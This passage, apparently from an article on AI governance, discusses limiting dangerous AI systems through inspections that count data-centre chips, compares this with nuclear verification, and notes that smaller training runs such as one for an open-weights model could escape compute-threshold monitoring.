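Governments therefore have their best chance of limiting the number of dangerous systems before anyone trains or publishes them. A country could agree to let inspectors count the chips in its largest data centres, much as it lets them measure uranium, without revealing how its models work. But demand for nuclear technology is not comparable to demand for AI, and a limit would hurt every business that relies on the leading models.

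The facilities that inspectors would need to watch may also get smaller. Inspectors who watched only training runs as large as the one for xAI's Grok 4 would have missed the much smaller run for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, whose weights, unlike Grok 4's, anyone can download.
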